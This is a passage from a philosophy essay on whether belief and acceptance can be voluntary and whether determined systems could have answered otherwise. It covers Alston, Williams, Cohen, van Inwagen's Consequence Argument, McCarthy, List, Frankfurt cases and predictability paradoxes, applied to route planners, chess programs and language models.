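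In *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, Nadarevic and Bell (2024) used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing in a preregistered study of 208 people. Each participant read 60 claims about invented brands, each with a "true" badge, a "false" badge or no badge. If the mind tags only falsehoods, people should remember "false" badges better, because a claim with a "true" badge would leave the same trace as a claim with no badge. In the group that saw mostly true claims, the estimated probability of remembering the badge on a recognized claim was 0.62 for "true" and 0.66 for "false". In the group that saw mostly false claims, it was 0.61 for "true" and 0.57 for "false". The model fitted just as well with equal memory assumed for both badges. The result counts against Spinozan tagging, but it does not directly test the effect of distraction because nobody interrupted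 the participants.

Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Plausibility matters*, replicated the Hopi experiment with statements that varied in plausibility. People showed no bias towards truth for the implausible ones, which they seemed to encode as false from the start. Ford and Nadarevic (2025), in *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity*, found a similar pattern of answers but traced it to guessing and to memory for the statements themselves. People remembered a statement's true or false label better when it clashed with the statement's plausibility.

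Some evidence still favours Spinoza. Participants in *Processing of veracity cues* mistook sentences labelled false for true ones more often than the reverse. *Belief*, a more recent defence of the Spinozan view, cites experiments in which repeated exposure led people to rate even the claim "The Earth is a perfect square" as truer. The philosopher Mandelbaum (2014) argues that people generally believe what they hear even when they know it is false, much as someone can get angry at a rock while knowing the anger makes no sense.

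It now looks doubtful that people must believe a statement before they can understand it. But even if they can understand a statement without judging it, as Descartes thought, it does not follow that they choose the judgement. The students who remembered a sentence as false did so because they had seen it labelled false on a screen. People may also begin to appraise a statement without deciding to. Isberner and Richter gave readers tasks such as judging a colour and found that readers had more trouble answering yes when a word was implausible in its context, which suggests that they monitor plausibility without intending to. The Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what’s true or false?* mentions the sentence "soft soap is edible", which people quickly recognize as false even when distracted.

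### Believing for a reward

Suppose someone offers you a million pounds to believe, within the next minute, that it is raining in the room you are in. You can say that it is raining, open an umbrella and picture drops landing on the carpet. However much you want the money, you will probably go on believing that the room is dry, because you can see that it is. If you turned on the sprinklers, you would believe that water was falling, but only because you could see it.

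In "The Deontological Conception of Epistemic Justification" (1988), the American philosopher William Alston set a similar test by asking whether readers could believe that the United States is still a British colony if someone offered them 500 million dollars to do so. People can raise an arm simply by deciding to, and they can open a door by pushing it, but Alston argued that they have no such control over their beliefs. They can influence their beliefs indirectly, by choosing what to read, whom to talk to and how carefully to check, but they normally can't use these choices to acquire a belief they have picked in advance. Alston used this to argue against the view that people have duties about what to believe, because a duty to do something seems to require the ability to do it.

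Alston presented this inability as a fact about human psychology. The British philosopher Bernard Williams had argued for something stronger in "Deciding to Believe" (1973). People cannot blush at will either, but Williams thought that the limit on belief comes from what belief is:

1. To believe something is to take it to be true.
2. If I could acquire beliefs at will, I could acquire them whether or not they were true, and I would know that I could.
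3. I cannot regard a state of mind as my view of how things are while knowing that I produced it without regard to how things are.
4. So I cannot acquire a belief at will in full awareness of what I am doing.

Williams did not deny that people can arrange to have false beliefs. A father whose son has apparently drowned might go to a hypnotist to make himself believe that his son is alive. For the treatment to work, though, he would have to forget why he had gone.

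Jonathan Bennett's "Why Is Belief Involuntary?" (1990) identified a gap in the argument. Bennett imagined a community whose members can acquire beliefs at will but immediately forget that they did so. They never have to regard a belief as their view of the world while knowing that they made it up, so Williams's third step does not rule them out. Williams may have shown only that people cannot keep a belief while knowing that they acquired it at will. Bennett's community is imaginary, however, and real people still could not earn the reward by choosing to believe that it is raining indoors.

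### Beliefs that answer to reasons

Some philosophers accept that nobody can believe it is raining just because they are offered money to, but deny that this makes belief unfree. Matthias Steup defends this position in "Doxastic Freedom" (2008). He builds on the compatibilist idea that an action can be free when the agent performs it in response to reasons. A belief that responds to evidence would then be free in the same sense. For example, you believe that the carpet is dry because you looked at it, and if you had seen a puddle, you would have believed it was wet.

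Failing to believe something absurd also resembles some failures to act. A loving mother may be unable to bring herself to hurt her child for money, because everything she cares about counts against it. Few people would conclude that her conduct is outside her control.

The comparison is imperfect, because most people would hop around a garden for enough money, with no other reason to do so, but no sum would make them believe it was raining. Steup's defenders can answer that money is a reason to hop but not evidence of rain. A juror who ignores a bribe and considers only the evidence is hardly less free for doing so.

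In "Controlling Attitudes" (2006), Pamela Hieronymi concedes more to Alston and Williams, agreeing that belief is not voluntary. A belief embodies the believer's answer to whether something is so, and people settle that question by considering what bears on it. A reward for believing bears instead on whether the belief would be good to have. But Hieronymi argues that because a belief is the person's own answer, the person is answerable for it. You can ask a colleague why she thinks a bridge is closed and expect her to give grounds, whereas if you ask why she has a headache, she can only tell you the cause.

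On either view, a command is not itself evidence. An officer can order a soldier to say that the enemy has retreated, and the soldier can obey at once. But the order gives him no reason to believe it unless he thinks the officer knows where the enemy is.

### Accepting a premise without believing it

Even people who cannot choose their beliefs can often choose what to assume. In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), the British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen defined belief as a disposition to feel that a claim is true when one considers the matter. He defined acceptance as a policy of using the claim as a premise when deciding what to do or think, whether or not one feels it to be true. Cohen held that belief is involuntary but that people can accept a premise at will.

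A lawyer doubts her client's claim that he was at the cinema during a burglary, and would put the chance that it is true at three in ten. Even so, she reasons from it when preparing his defence. If he was at the cinema, the witness who identified him was mistaken, so she asks how good the street lighting was and looks for someone who saw him buy a ticket. She has adopted the claim as a guide to her work on the case, but she still doubts it and would not rely on it elsewhere.

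The philosopher Michael Bratman made a related distinction in "Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context" (1992). A reasonable person's beliefs depend on the evidence and do not change from one task to another, while what she takes for granted in planning can also depend on what is at stake. In Bratman's example, someone who believes that a chair and a long ladder are equally likely to be in good condition may check only the ladder before using it, because a broken ladder would do more harm.

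This distinction also explains some apparent cases of choosing to believe. Alston discussed a military commander who must plan without knowing where the enemy is. The commander can choose an assumption and base orders on it, but is still uncertain. When evidence is evenly balanced, people who say they have decided to believe something may have decided only to act as if it were true.

### What a machine would need

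If belief requires a feeling that something is true, as Cohen held, a machine without feelings has no beliefs, but it could still use a claim as a premise. The route planner described earlier treats a bridge as closed once the probability of closure exceeds 0.9, and one passing driver's report left that probability at 0.69. Suppose the same program also directs ambulances, and its programmer set their threshold at 0.5 because a delay could kill a patient. At 0.69, it would send the ambulances another way but let the delivery drivers cross. Its probability estimate is the same in both cases, but it uses different premises, as Bratman's climber does.

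A machine therefore needs something like acceptance for a claim to guide what it does. It also needs a state that tracks the evidence, or it would adopt premises without appraising them. This state has to serve some of the functions of belief, but it does not have to be under voluntary control. A planner that could raise its estimate of the probability of closure in return for a reward would be a worse judge of reports.

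The planner still differs from the lawyer in a way that matters to Cohen. The lawyer adopted her premise as a policy and can decide to abandon it, while the programmer chose the thresholds that determine when the planner adopts a premise. If acceptance requires choosing a policy, the planner only behaves as if it accepts premises. But people usually accept evidence without making such a choice. They accept that a carpet is dry or that a train is late because of what they see and hear.

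If people accept evidence without choosing what to believe, acceptance does not require voluntary control over belief, and a machine's lack of that control does not by itself disqualify it. A sceptic could reply that people do not accept evidence either, but this would leave the word "accept" with little use. It would be more plausible to hold that involuntary belief counts as acceptance only in someone who can decide, as people do, whether to look again, whom to ask and when to stop investigating. That objection would not apply equally to every machine, since some programs select their own searches and others only process the input they are given.

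The similarity to human belief does not show that a machine can accept or reject influence, because many things respond involuntarily without accepting anything. A thermometer responds to heat, and skin to sunlight, without appraising any claim.

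## Whether a determined system could have answered otherwise

When the highway authority reports that a bridge is closed, the route planner's code, stored figures and input allow only one result, and the planner adopts the report. According to the argument from alternatives, the planner therefore could not have declined the report and did not really accept it. The Stoics replied that acceptance does not need an alternative. Many later philosophers have replied that a determined system does have alternatives, once "could have" is properly understood. The American philosopher Peter van Inwagen made the best-known case against this later reply.

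### The Consequence Argument

Van Inwagen (2009), in *Metaphysics*, compares a person making a decision to someone hesitating at a fork in a road. To have free will is to be able, at least sometimes, to take more than one fork. In the introduction to *Thinking about Free Will*, he explains why he thinks determinism rules this out. Suppose Alice lives in a deterministic world and is going to remain in prison. If she can escape, she can bring about a future in which she escapes. But any such future would have to break off abruptly from the actual past, follow from a past that was different all the way back to the Big Bang, or obey different laws of nature. Van Inwagen thinks it obvious that Alice can't bring about any of these futures.

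His formal version, the Consequence Argument, appeared in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). Hausmann (2025), in *How to Make Beta Better*, sets it out step by step. "Np" means that p is true and that no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether p. The box □ means "necessarily" and the arrow means "if … then". The argument uses two rules:

Rule alpha: from □p, infer Np.

Rule beta: from Np and N(p → q), infer Nq.

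According to Alpha, nobody has a choice about necessary truths, such as 2 + 2 = 4. Beta is also easy to believe. If nobody has a choice about whether a volcano erupts, or about whether a village burns if it does, then nobody seems to have a choice about whether the village burns.

Let p0 describe the whole world at some time before there were any people, let l state the laws of nature, and let p be any truth, such as that Alice stays in prison.

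1. □((p0 & l) → p), because determinism is true.
2. □(p0 → (l → p)), which rearranges step 1.
3. N(p0 → (l → p)), from step 2 by alpha.
4. Np0, because no one has a choice about the remote past.
5. N(l → p), from steps 3 and 4 by beta.
6. Nl, because no one has a choice about the laws of nature.
7. Np, from steps 5 and 6 by beta.

A version for machines is shorter. Let c describe the system's code and parameters and state that the hardware is running the code correctly. Let i describe the input and stored state, and r the response.

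1. □(c → (i → r)), because the system is deterministic.
2. N(c → (i → r)), by alpha.
3. Nc, because the system has no choice about its code and parameters.
4. N(i → r), from steps 2 and 3 by beta.
5. Ni, because the system has no choice about its input and stored state.
6. Nr, from steps 4 and 5 by beta.

Here the meaning of N has to change from "no one ever had a choice" to "the system itself has no choice", because engineers had a choice about the code (c) and users had a choice about what they typed (i). The system plausibly has no choice about its code. Whether it has a choice about its input is less obvious, because a chatbot's context includes its own earlier replies, and some programs choose which web pages to read. But the code and the input at the time also determined each of those earlier outputs, so a defender can apply the argument to the system's first output, then to its second,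 and so on up to the present one.

### The untossed coin

In 1996, Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed that beta is invalid as van Inwagen first defined N. Their counterexample is a coin that someone could have tossed but didn't. Nobody can choose which way a coin falls, so nobody had a choice about the truth that it did not fall heads, or about the truth that it did not fall tails. Alpha and beta together imply that if nobody has a choice about either of two truths, nobody has a choice about their combination. But the person holding the coin did have a choice about the combined truth that it fell neither heads nor tails, since tossing it would have made that false.

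The example works only if there is no fact about how the coin would have landed if it had been tossed. If it would have landed heads, then its owner could have made "it did not fall heads" false just by tossing it. *Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)* (2022) therefore finds beta valid on a theory of conditionals in which there is always such a fact. Most of beta's defenders have instead repaired the definition.

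Van Inwagen's repair replaces "no one has a choice about p" with "p is an untouchable truth". A truth is untouchable if no one has ever been able to do anything such that, if they had done it, the truth might have been false. If the owner had tossed the coin, it might have fallen heads, so "it did not fall heads" is not untouchable and the counterexample fails. The philosopher Michael Huemer proposed an equivalent definition, on which an untouchable truth would still have been true whichever of the things they were able to do anyone had done.

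Hausmann proves that the repaired rule is valid, using only standard logic for statements about what would have happened. If p and "if p then q" would both still have been true whatever anyone did, then q would have been too. The definition has some strange results. For example, a barber who shaves himself counts as able to make it false that 2 + 2 = 5, simply because it is false and he does something he is able to do. Hausmann accepts this as a consequence of using a technical term. His proof does not establish whether the remote past and the laws of nature are untouchable.

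David Lewis, whose definition of influence applies to the planner's reports, argued in "Are We Free to Break the Laws?" (1981) that he could be able to act otherwise in a deterministic world without having any power to break its laws. Suppose he kept his hand down in such a world. If he had raised it, the laws or the past would have been slightly different, but raising his hand would not have caused that difference, because it would have been there already.

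The planner illustrates Lewis's point. Its stored likelihood ratio for the highway authority, 99, raised the probability of closure to 0.96, above the threshold of 0.9. For the planner to have declined the report, something would have had to be different. Its stored ratio might have been 30, for example, which would have given a probability of only 0.88. Declining would not have changed the ratio from 99 to 30, because the lower ratio would already have been stored and would have led the planner to decline.

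If the planner was able to decline, "the stored ratio is 99" is not an untouchable truth, because it might have been false if the planner had declined. Anyone who insists that it is untouchable must already hold that the planner was unable to decline, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. Van Inwagen has answered that Lewis still credits people with an incredible power, the ability to do things that would require a miracle. Those who find it obvious that Alice cannot do anything that needs a different past will probably side with van Inwagen. For everyone else, the argument shows that compatibilists need an account of an ability that someone can have even when the past and the laws ensure that they won't use it.

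### Abilities that go unused

The simplest account comes from the British philosopher G. E. Moore, who suggested in *Ethics* (1912) that "she could have done otherwise" may mean "she would have done otherwise if she had chosen to". This can be true in a deterministic world, because it describes what would have happened if she had chosen differently. Moore's account is also right in easy cases. A guest who stays at a party could have left, but a prisoner could not, because the door would have stayed locked whatever she chose.

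The American philosopher Keith Lehrer gave a counterexample in 1968. He imagined being offered a bowl of red sweets when he had a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they reminded him of drops of blood, and couldn't bring himself to choose one. If he had chosen to take a sweet, he would have taken it, since nothing physical would have stopped him. But he was not able to take one, because he was not able to choose to.

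A machine can have the same problem. A second route planner might have a fault in the step that compares probabilities with the threshold, so that no report ever passes. If this planner had marked the report as adopted, it would have sent drivers another way, as the working planner did. Both planners therefore meet Moore's condition, although the faulty one can't adopt any report.

One could add that the agent must have been able to choose differently, but this ability needs explaining too. List quotes the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who say that some artificial agents could have acted differently had they chosen differently. In their view, these agents could also have chosen differently, because they are "interactive, informed, autonomous and adaptive". This explanation relies on features that the system has all the time, whatever it chooses.

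More recent compatibilists, including Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Smith, develop this idea by treating abilities as dispositions or bundles of dispositions. A sugar lump is soluble even while it is dry, and Chrysippus's jewel is fragile even if nobody ever breaks it. Similarly, a pianist keeps her ability to play while she is asleep. Lehrer's man lacks the relevant disposition, because he would not choose a red sweet out of hunger, out of politeness or for a large reward. The working planner has a disposition to decline poorly supported reports, and it keeps that disposition while it adopts a well-supported one. The faulty planner has no disposition to adopt any report. Unlike Moore's condition, this account implies that only the working planner could have answered otherwise.

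Traditional compatibilists also distinguish making sure that someone won't do something from making them unable to do it. Schlosser notes in *Manipulation and the zygote argument* that these compatibilists can say a manipulated person kept the ability to act otherwise, even though the manipulation guaranteed that the person wouldn't. He adds that most philosophers now reject this kind of compatibilism.

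Critics object that a system can have a general ability and still be unable to use it on a particular occasion. A pianist locked in a room with no piano has the general ability to play, but she can't play there. Likewise, the planner could decline reports in general but may not have been able to decline this one, given the 99 in its table. A compatibilist can answer that the pianist can't play even if she wants to, whereas nothing stopped the planner from declining. It adopted the report because the report passed its test, and counting this as an inability would mean treating good evidence as an obstacle.

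### What a chess program can do but won't

Programmers have a practical need for the word "can", because a program that decides by comparing moves has to consider moves it will not make. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, worked out a definition with Patrick Hayes in 1969, which McCarthy (2000) restates. They picture the world as a set of deterministic machines joined by signal lines. To find out what one machine can do, you cut its output lines and imagine putting any signals you like on them. The machine can bring about a result if some sequence of signals would bring it about. You ignore whatever determines the signals the machine will actually send.

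In their example, three machines all start in state 0. The second keeps a running total, adding whatever the first sends and twice whatever the third sends. At the first step, the first machine sends 2 and the third sends 0, so the total goes from 0 to 2. The total never falls, so it will never be 1. The first machine could have made it 1 by sending 1 instead of 2, but the third could not have, because the 2 from the first would have taken the total past 1 whatever the third sent. McCarthy describes the first machine's situation as "I can, but I won't," a remark he credits to Sarah McCarthy, aged four.

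Suppose a chess program has one move that gives checkmate and another, a blunder, that would let its opponent give checkmate next turn. It scores the winning move at 1,000, the blunder at −1,000 and every other move in between, and it plays the move with the highest score. To apply the definition, we replace the program's output with the blunder. The move is legal, so the game continues and the opponent wins. So the program can lose from this position, although it won't. It can't win by moving a rook diagonally, because no output would make that move legal.

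Whether a determined system could have answered otherwise depends on where you draw the line between the system and its surroundings. If you draw it at a person's joints, he can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would get him over it. If you draw it at the nerves that control his muscles, he can no longer do that, but he can ride a unicycle without having learned how. If you draw it further in, at the point where he decides what to do, he can't dial the president's private number, because he doesn't know it. McCarthy did not think that any one of these senses of "can" was the correct one. Similarly, if you draw the line at a language model's output, the model can type any password, including those that weren't in its training data.

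McCarthy accepted that "can" in this sense depends on a machine's place in the system, not on what is inside it. By that definition, a die in the chess program's place could also blunder or win, which gives an incompatibilist an easy reply. The definition shows that the position offered two outcomes, but not that this particular program, with its scoring rule, had the power to produce either.

McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, went on to describe what a system needs on the inside. A system has this minimal kind of free will if it works out the consequences of alternative actions and then takes the action whose result it prefers. For two actions a1 and a2 in a situation s, the rule is:

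Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) = a1 if the actor prefers Result(a1, s) to Result(a2, s), and a2 otherwise.

The rule allows only one choice, but applying it requires a result for both actions, including the one that will never happen. McCarthy's example is greedy John, who compares a future in which he has two million dollars with one in which he has one million, and picks the richer one. A noughts-and-crosses program qualifies if it compares the results of its possible moves, but not if it looks up the same moves in a table, even though no opponent could tell the two programs apart.

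The route planner, with its fixed threshold of 0.9, is more like the table. A new version could compare consequences instead. Suppose a detour adds 18 minutes, and driving to a closed bridge and turning back adds 20. If the probability that the bridge is closed is 0.96, ignoring the report would add 19.2 minutes on average, so the new planner takes the detour. At 0.69, ignoring it would add only 13.8 minutes, so the planner takes the bridge. The two planners make the same choice at every probability, because 18 divided by 20 is 0.9, but only the new one has alternatives in McCarthy's sense.

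The difference is real and helps explain what the chess program does. It gave checkmate partly because it had scored the blunder lower. But comparing consequences seems more important for requests than for claims. Someone who looks out of the window and accepts that it is raining has not worked out what would follow from believing it is dry.

### Two levels of description

List looks for alternatives at what he calls the macro-level, where some computers can be described in terms of beliefs, goals and choices. A computer can also be described in terms of binary operations in its circuits, which List calls the micro-level. The macro-level description is coarser, so many different microstates can realise the same macro-level state.

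Suppose a toy system has two microstates, a and b. Both realise the same agent-level state, M, in which the system has read a claim and finds it fairly credible but has not yet decided whether to accept it.

| Microstate | Agent-level state | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| a | M | The system accepts the claim |
| b | M | The system rejects the claim |

Given micro-state a, the system can only accept, and given micro-state b, it can only reject. Given only the agent-level state M, both are possible. The system can therefore be deterministic at the micro-level and indeterministic at the agent level without contradiction. List holds that the agent level is the relevant one when we ask whether an agent could have chosen otherwise. The difference between a and b might be as small as the rounding differences that made Qwen3's texts about Feynman diverge.

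One could object that M only looks open because it leaves something out. A coin hidden under someone's hand may be heads or tails as far as we know, but it has already landed. In a similar example from McCarthy, superhuman Martians could calculate a chess program's next move from its electronics, while a human player may only be able to narrow it down to two. He calls the human's model a nondeterministic approximation.

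List can reply that the openness of M does not depend on what anybody knows. The Martians may know that the system is in a, but they too would find that M is sometimes followed by acceptance and sometimes by rejection, which is a fact about how the two levels fit together. List also argues that if we can't explain a system well without treating it as an agent with options, this is evidence that the options are real, just as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity is real.

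This answers the charge of ignorance, but a critic can still ask why only the agent-level past should count. Birch (2020), in *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument*, points out that List's definition of what an agent can do holds the agent-level past fixed but lets the physical past vary. Incompatibilists think the physical past limits us too, so the definition assumes what is in dispute. Birch concludes that List has stated compatibilism precisely but has not argued for it.

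Birch then rebuilds the Consequence Argument to cover both levels. He counts a future as open to an agent only if it is also open at the physical level, and he adds the premise that no one can change which agent-level states the physical states realise. By this argument, the toy system has no choice about accepting, because it has no choice about having been in state a, about the laws that take it from a to its next state, or about the fact that this next state realises acceptance.

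List considers it a category mistake to argue across levels in this way. Birch replies that people mix levels all the time and still make sense, as when someone says she can try to stop a virus spreading but can't stop it mutating. He concedes that a compatibilist may deny that an agent's options have to be physically open. The disagreement is then much like the one between Lewis and van Inwagen.

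List's proposal also may not leave both outcomes possible when the evidence is overwhelming. Both are possible given M only if some of the microstates that realise M lead to acceptance and others to rejection, and with overwhelming evidence all of them may lead to acceptance. List discusses Martin Luther, who supposedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when the Church told him to renounce his criticism of it. List thinks Luther could have renounced it, but only by abandoning his values. On the definition by levels, this is true only if some physical state compatible with everything Luther believed and valued would have led him to renounce his criticism, and it is not obvious that there was one.

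List denies that a chess computer has alternatives, because we can describe it just as well as a function from each position to the next, without mentioning choice. He would presumably say the same about the route planner. McCarthy attributes alternatives to chess programs because of how they work inside, whereas List attributes them only to systems too complex to explain without mentioning choice.

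### Accepting without an alternative

In a 2009 survey, 59% of the philosophers who responded accepted compatibilism or leaned towards it. Van Inwagen warns that many of them may agree with him that determinism takes away the ability to do otherwise, and call themselves compatibilists because they think moral responsibility does not require it. Harry Frankfurt did more than anyone to make this view popular, with his article "Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility" (1969).

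In Frankfurt's example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black would rather not interfere, so he waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If it becomes clear that Jones is going to decide against the action, Black will make him decide in favour of it. Jones decides to perform the action for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he seems just as responsible as he would have been if Black had not been there.

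A similar case works for acceptance. Engineers give the route planner a monitor that reads its internal state and forces it to adopt the closure report if it is about to decline. The highway authority's report arrives, the planner adopts it, and the monitor never acts. The planner could not have ended up declining the report. But the report led to its adoption in the same way as it would have without the monitor, so it would be odd if installing the monitor had turned an acceptance into something else.

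The main objection, developed by David Widerker and Robert Kane, concerns how Black knows what Jones is about to decide. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, Jones's decision was already determined, and an incompatibilist won't agree that he was responsible for it. If the sign does not guarantee the decision, Jones could still have decided otherwise after giving it. Because the planner is deterministic, the monitor can read such a sign from the planner's memory. A critic will therefore say that the planner lacked alternatives before anyone installed the monitor, and so never accepted anything. The example won't persuade this critic, but it does require the critic to explain why determinism prevents acceptance when a monitor that removes the alternative and never acts does not seem to.

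Van Inwagen himself argues that responsibility can depend on alternatives a person had long ago. He imagines a corrupt, middle-aged politician who can no longer refuse a bribe when he thinks nobody will find out. The politician is still responsible for the harm that results, because as a young man he freely made the choices that corrupted him. Van Inwagen needs those earlier choices to explain why we may blame the politician, but we can recognize that he accepts the bribe without knowing about them.

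Another of van Inwagen's conclusions makes it harder to believe that acceptance needs an alternative. He argues that someone who sees every reason to do one thing and no reason to do another cannot do the other. He concludes that free choices are rare and occur only when a person deliberates and finds no obvious answer. According to van Inwagen, the philosopher Daniel Dennett thanked him for "the lovely *reductio* of incompatibilism", meaning that the conclusion was absurd enough to refute the view behind it. Van Inwagen was discussing free action and did not mention acceptance. But if accepting a claim required the ability to reject it in his sense, a mathematician who followed a proof and saw that it was correct could not accept the theorem, because she could accept only theorems she had some reason to doubt.

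Being able to answer otherwise seems more important when someone makes a request. A program that carries out every instruction it receives does not seem to accept any of them, because it lacks a disposition to decline certain kinds of instructions. But a deterministic program can have that disposition.

### What a random choice adds

Most chatbots already choose their words partly at random, but chance does not obviously solve any problem that determinism poses. Van Inwagen, who believes that free will exists and is incompatible with determinism, has explained why with a thought experiment. He imagines that Alice is deciding whether to lie or tell the truth and that nothing determines which she will do. After she decides, God returns the universe to the moment before her decision a thousand times and lets it run again each time. In the passage that Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* quotes,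 Alice tells the truth 493 times and lies 508 times, counting the original occasion. Anyone watching would come to think that what she does in the next replay is a matter of chance.

With a language model, people can run the replays. Suppose that a user corrects a model's mistake, and the model gives a probability of 0.7 to replies that accept the correction and 0.3 to replies that reject it. The decoder draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the model accepts if the number is below 0.7. In a thousand runs, the model will accept about 700 times. The runs in which it accepts differ from the others only in the number drawn, which has nothing to do with whether the correction is right.

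In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, Shabo argues that libertarians, who think that free choices exist and are undetermined, cannot plausibly distinguish such choices from openly randomized results. A language model's output is such a result, because its makers openly randomized it. The random numbers usually come from a seed, so the machine version of the Consequence Argument can include the seed in the stored state, and its conclusion still follows. Noise from a physical source would make the system indeterministic, but the system would have no more choice about the noise than about its code.

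Pruss (2022), in a post on the replay argument, objects that not every possible result of the replays can be evidence against the agent's control. If the agent, Alice, did the same thing every time, this would be evidence that she lacked control, so some other result must be neutral or count in her favour. He thinks a stable mixture of lies and truths is such a result. He may be right that a mixture is consistent with control, but it doesn't follow that the randomness provides the control.

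In the language model, the quality of the correction can affect the 0.7 probability of acceptance. Suppose that a well-supported correction raises it to 0.95 and a silly one lowers it to 0.02. If the model always gave the more probable reply, as at temperature zero, it would accept every well-supported correction and reject every silly one. With random sampling, it would reject one in twenty of the well-supported corrections and accept one in fifty of the silly ones. Random sampling makes other answers possible, but it also makes the model's response depend slightly less on the merits of the correction.

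## Systems that are told what they will do

If a system's rule, state and input allow only one response, someone who knew all three could apparently work out that response and tell the system in advance. But the announcement is itself an input, and the system may respond by doing something other than what was announced. Several philosophers have looked to this possibility for a kind of freedom that a determined system could have.

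### The two-lamp device

Suppose a box has two lamps and a button for each. You press a button to announce which lamp the box will light next, and the box lights the other one. The box is deterministic and anyone can learn its rule in a minute, but nobody can correctly announce to it which lamp it will light.

Let p be the announcement and g(p) the lamp that the box lights after receiving it. The announcement is true only if g(p) = p. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point of g. Here g(1) = 2 and g(2) = 1, so there is no fixed point. A deterministic box of this kind, if its response depends only on the announcement, must follow one of four rules:

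| Rule | After "lamp 1" | After "lamp 2" | True announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always light lamp 1 | Lamp 1 | Lamp 1 | "Lamp 1" |
| Always light lamp 2 | Lamp 2 | Lamp 2 | "Lamp 2" |
| Conform | Lamp 1 | Lamp 2 | Both |
| Defy | Lamp 2 | Lamp 1 | Neither |

*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) calls a mechanism "fatalist" if it does what it is told it will do and "contrapredictive" if it does something else. Both are equally deterministic, so determinism alone does not settle whether a mechanism can be given a true prediction of what it will do.

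### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Many announcements change what they predict without making it impossible to predict correctly. Suppose a radio station forecasts the share of drivers, p, who will take a certain bridge tomorrow, and the more traffic it forecasts, the more drivers avoid the bridge:

g(p) = 1 − 0.5p

If the station forecasts that everyone will take the bridge, only half do. But if it forecasts two-thirds, two-thirds take it, because 1 − 0.5 × 2/3 = 2/3. A station that didn't know the formula could approach this figure by repeatedly forecasting the share it last observed. A forecast of 100% would lead to 50%, a forecast of 50% to 75%, and a forecast of 75% to 62.5%.

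"The Predictability of Social Events", by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and a paper on election forecasts by the social scientist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a correct public forecast exists whenever the response to it is continuous, meaning that the response never jumps when the forecast changes slightly. When the forecast is a single percentage, the actual figure can't be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%, so unless the response jumps, at least one forecast from 0% to 100% must match the actual figure.

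Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, objected that voters' responses may well jump at 50%, because the predicted winner changes there. Suppose 55% of voters favour a candidate, but a forecast that she will win leads some of her supporters to vote for the underdog. If these supporters make up 10% of the electorate, she gets 45% after any forecast above 50% and 55% after any other forecast, so no public forecast of her vote can be right. If they make up only 3%, a forecast of 52% is correct.

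The two-lamp box's response also jumps, since there is nothing between lamp 1 and lamp 2. Forecasting a probability instead doesn't necessarily help the forecaster. Scriven suggested that someone you expect to choose certain options r% of the time can choose them (100 − r)% of the time, but this fails when r is 50, because the forecast is then correct. To defy every such forecast, the chooser needs a rule that jumps, such as never lighting lamp 1 after a forecast of 50% or more and always lighting it after a lower one.

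### MacKay's argument about assent

The Scottish physicist and brain researcher Donald MacKay argued in "On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice" (1960) that predictions of a choice have a peculiar status even when the chooser does not want to defy them. Suppose a scientist knows the complete state of Anna's brain and calculates that she will order tea.

1. Anna's beliefs depend on the state of her brain, so believing the prediction would change her brain.
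2. If the scientist calculated the prediction for her brain without that belief, the calculation would no longer apply to her once she believed it.
3. If the scientist allowed for the effect of her believing it, the calculation would not apply to her unless she did believe it.
4. So there is no prediction of her choice that Anna would be correct to believe and mistaken to disbelieve.

MacKay (1970), in *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself*, expressed this by saying that such a prediction lacks a claim to the chooser's "unconditional assent". A prediction has that claim if anyone who accepts the theory and data behind it is logically committed to accepting it. A forecast of an eclipse has it, since the moon will cover the sun whatever anyone believes. The box that conforms helps to explain the third step, because "lamp 1" comes true if you announce it, but "lamp 2" would also have come true if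 you had announced that instead.

Believing the prediction would change Anna's brain, but the argument does not show that it would change her order. She might order tea either way, and then she would be mistaken to disbelieve the prediction. MacKay's wording leaves some room for this, since he wrote that human actions "in significant cases" would not be determinate in his sense. Rummens and Cuypers read MacKay as counting a prediction as true only if it would remain true whether or not the agent heard or believed it. They find this standard implausible because what people do often depends on what they hear and believe. If Anna orders tea, the scientist's secret prediction was true.

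MacKay accepted that onlookers might be able to predict the choice. He showed at most that Anna need not regard her choice as settled while she is deciding. This does not affect the Consequence Argument, which concerns her power over the past and the laws of nature, not what she should believe.

### The paradox of predictability

Scriven went further and argued that a contrary person doesn't need to hear the prediction to defy it. If she has the predictor's information and enough computing power, she can work out the prediction herself and do the opposite. Scriven concluded that nobody could then infer a correct prediction from that information, even in secret, and that determinism therefore doesn't imply that everything is predictable.

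Scriven used an experiment to answer the objection that people can defy only mistaken predictions, and that someone who knew everything about him would predict something he couldn't avoid. A guesser announces whether Scriven will turn his head left or right, and he turns it the other way. An omniscient predictor would also have to say "left" or "right", so each guess has one chance in two of matching what that predictor would have said. Scriven defies every guess, and after ten rounds there is only one chance in 1,024 that none of them matched.

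He also noted that a computer could easily have the same motive, and that a chooser with n alternatives can defy at most n − 1 predictors. If one person tells the two-lamp box "lamp 1" and another tells it "lamp 2", one of them will be right.

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis, who later defined influence, and Richardson identified a hidden premise in the case where nobody announces the prediction, which is that both the predictor and the contrary person can finish their calculations. The predictor has to calculate what she will do, including how she will calculate the prediction, and she has to calculate what the predictor will conclude. Each may need more computing steps than the other has. If the predictor has enough steps to finish, she may run out before she discovers the prediction, and it will be correct. If she has enough, the predictor may run out and have to guess.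 Even if for every predictor there is someone who can escape it, it doesn't follow that any one person can escape them all.

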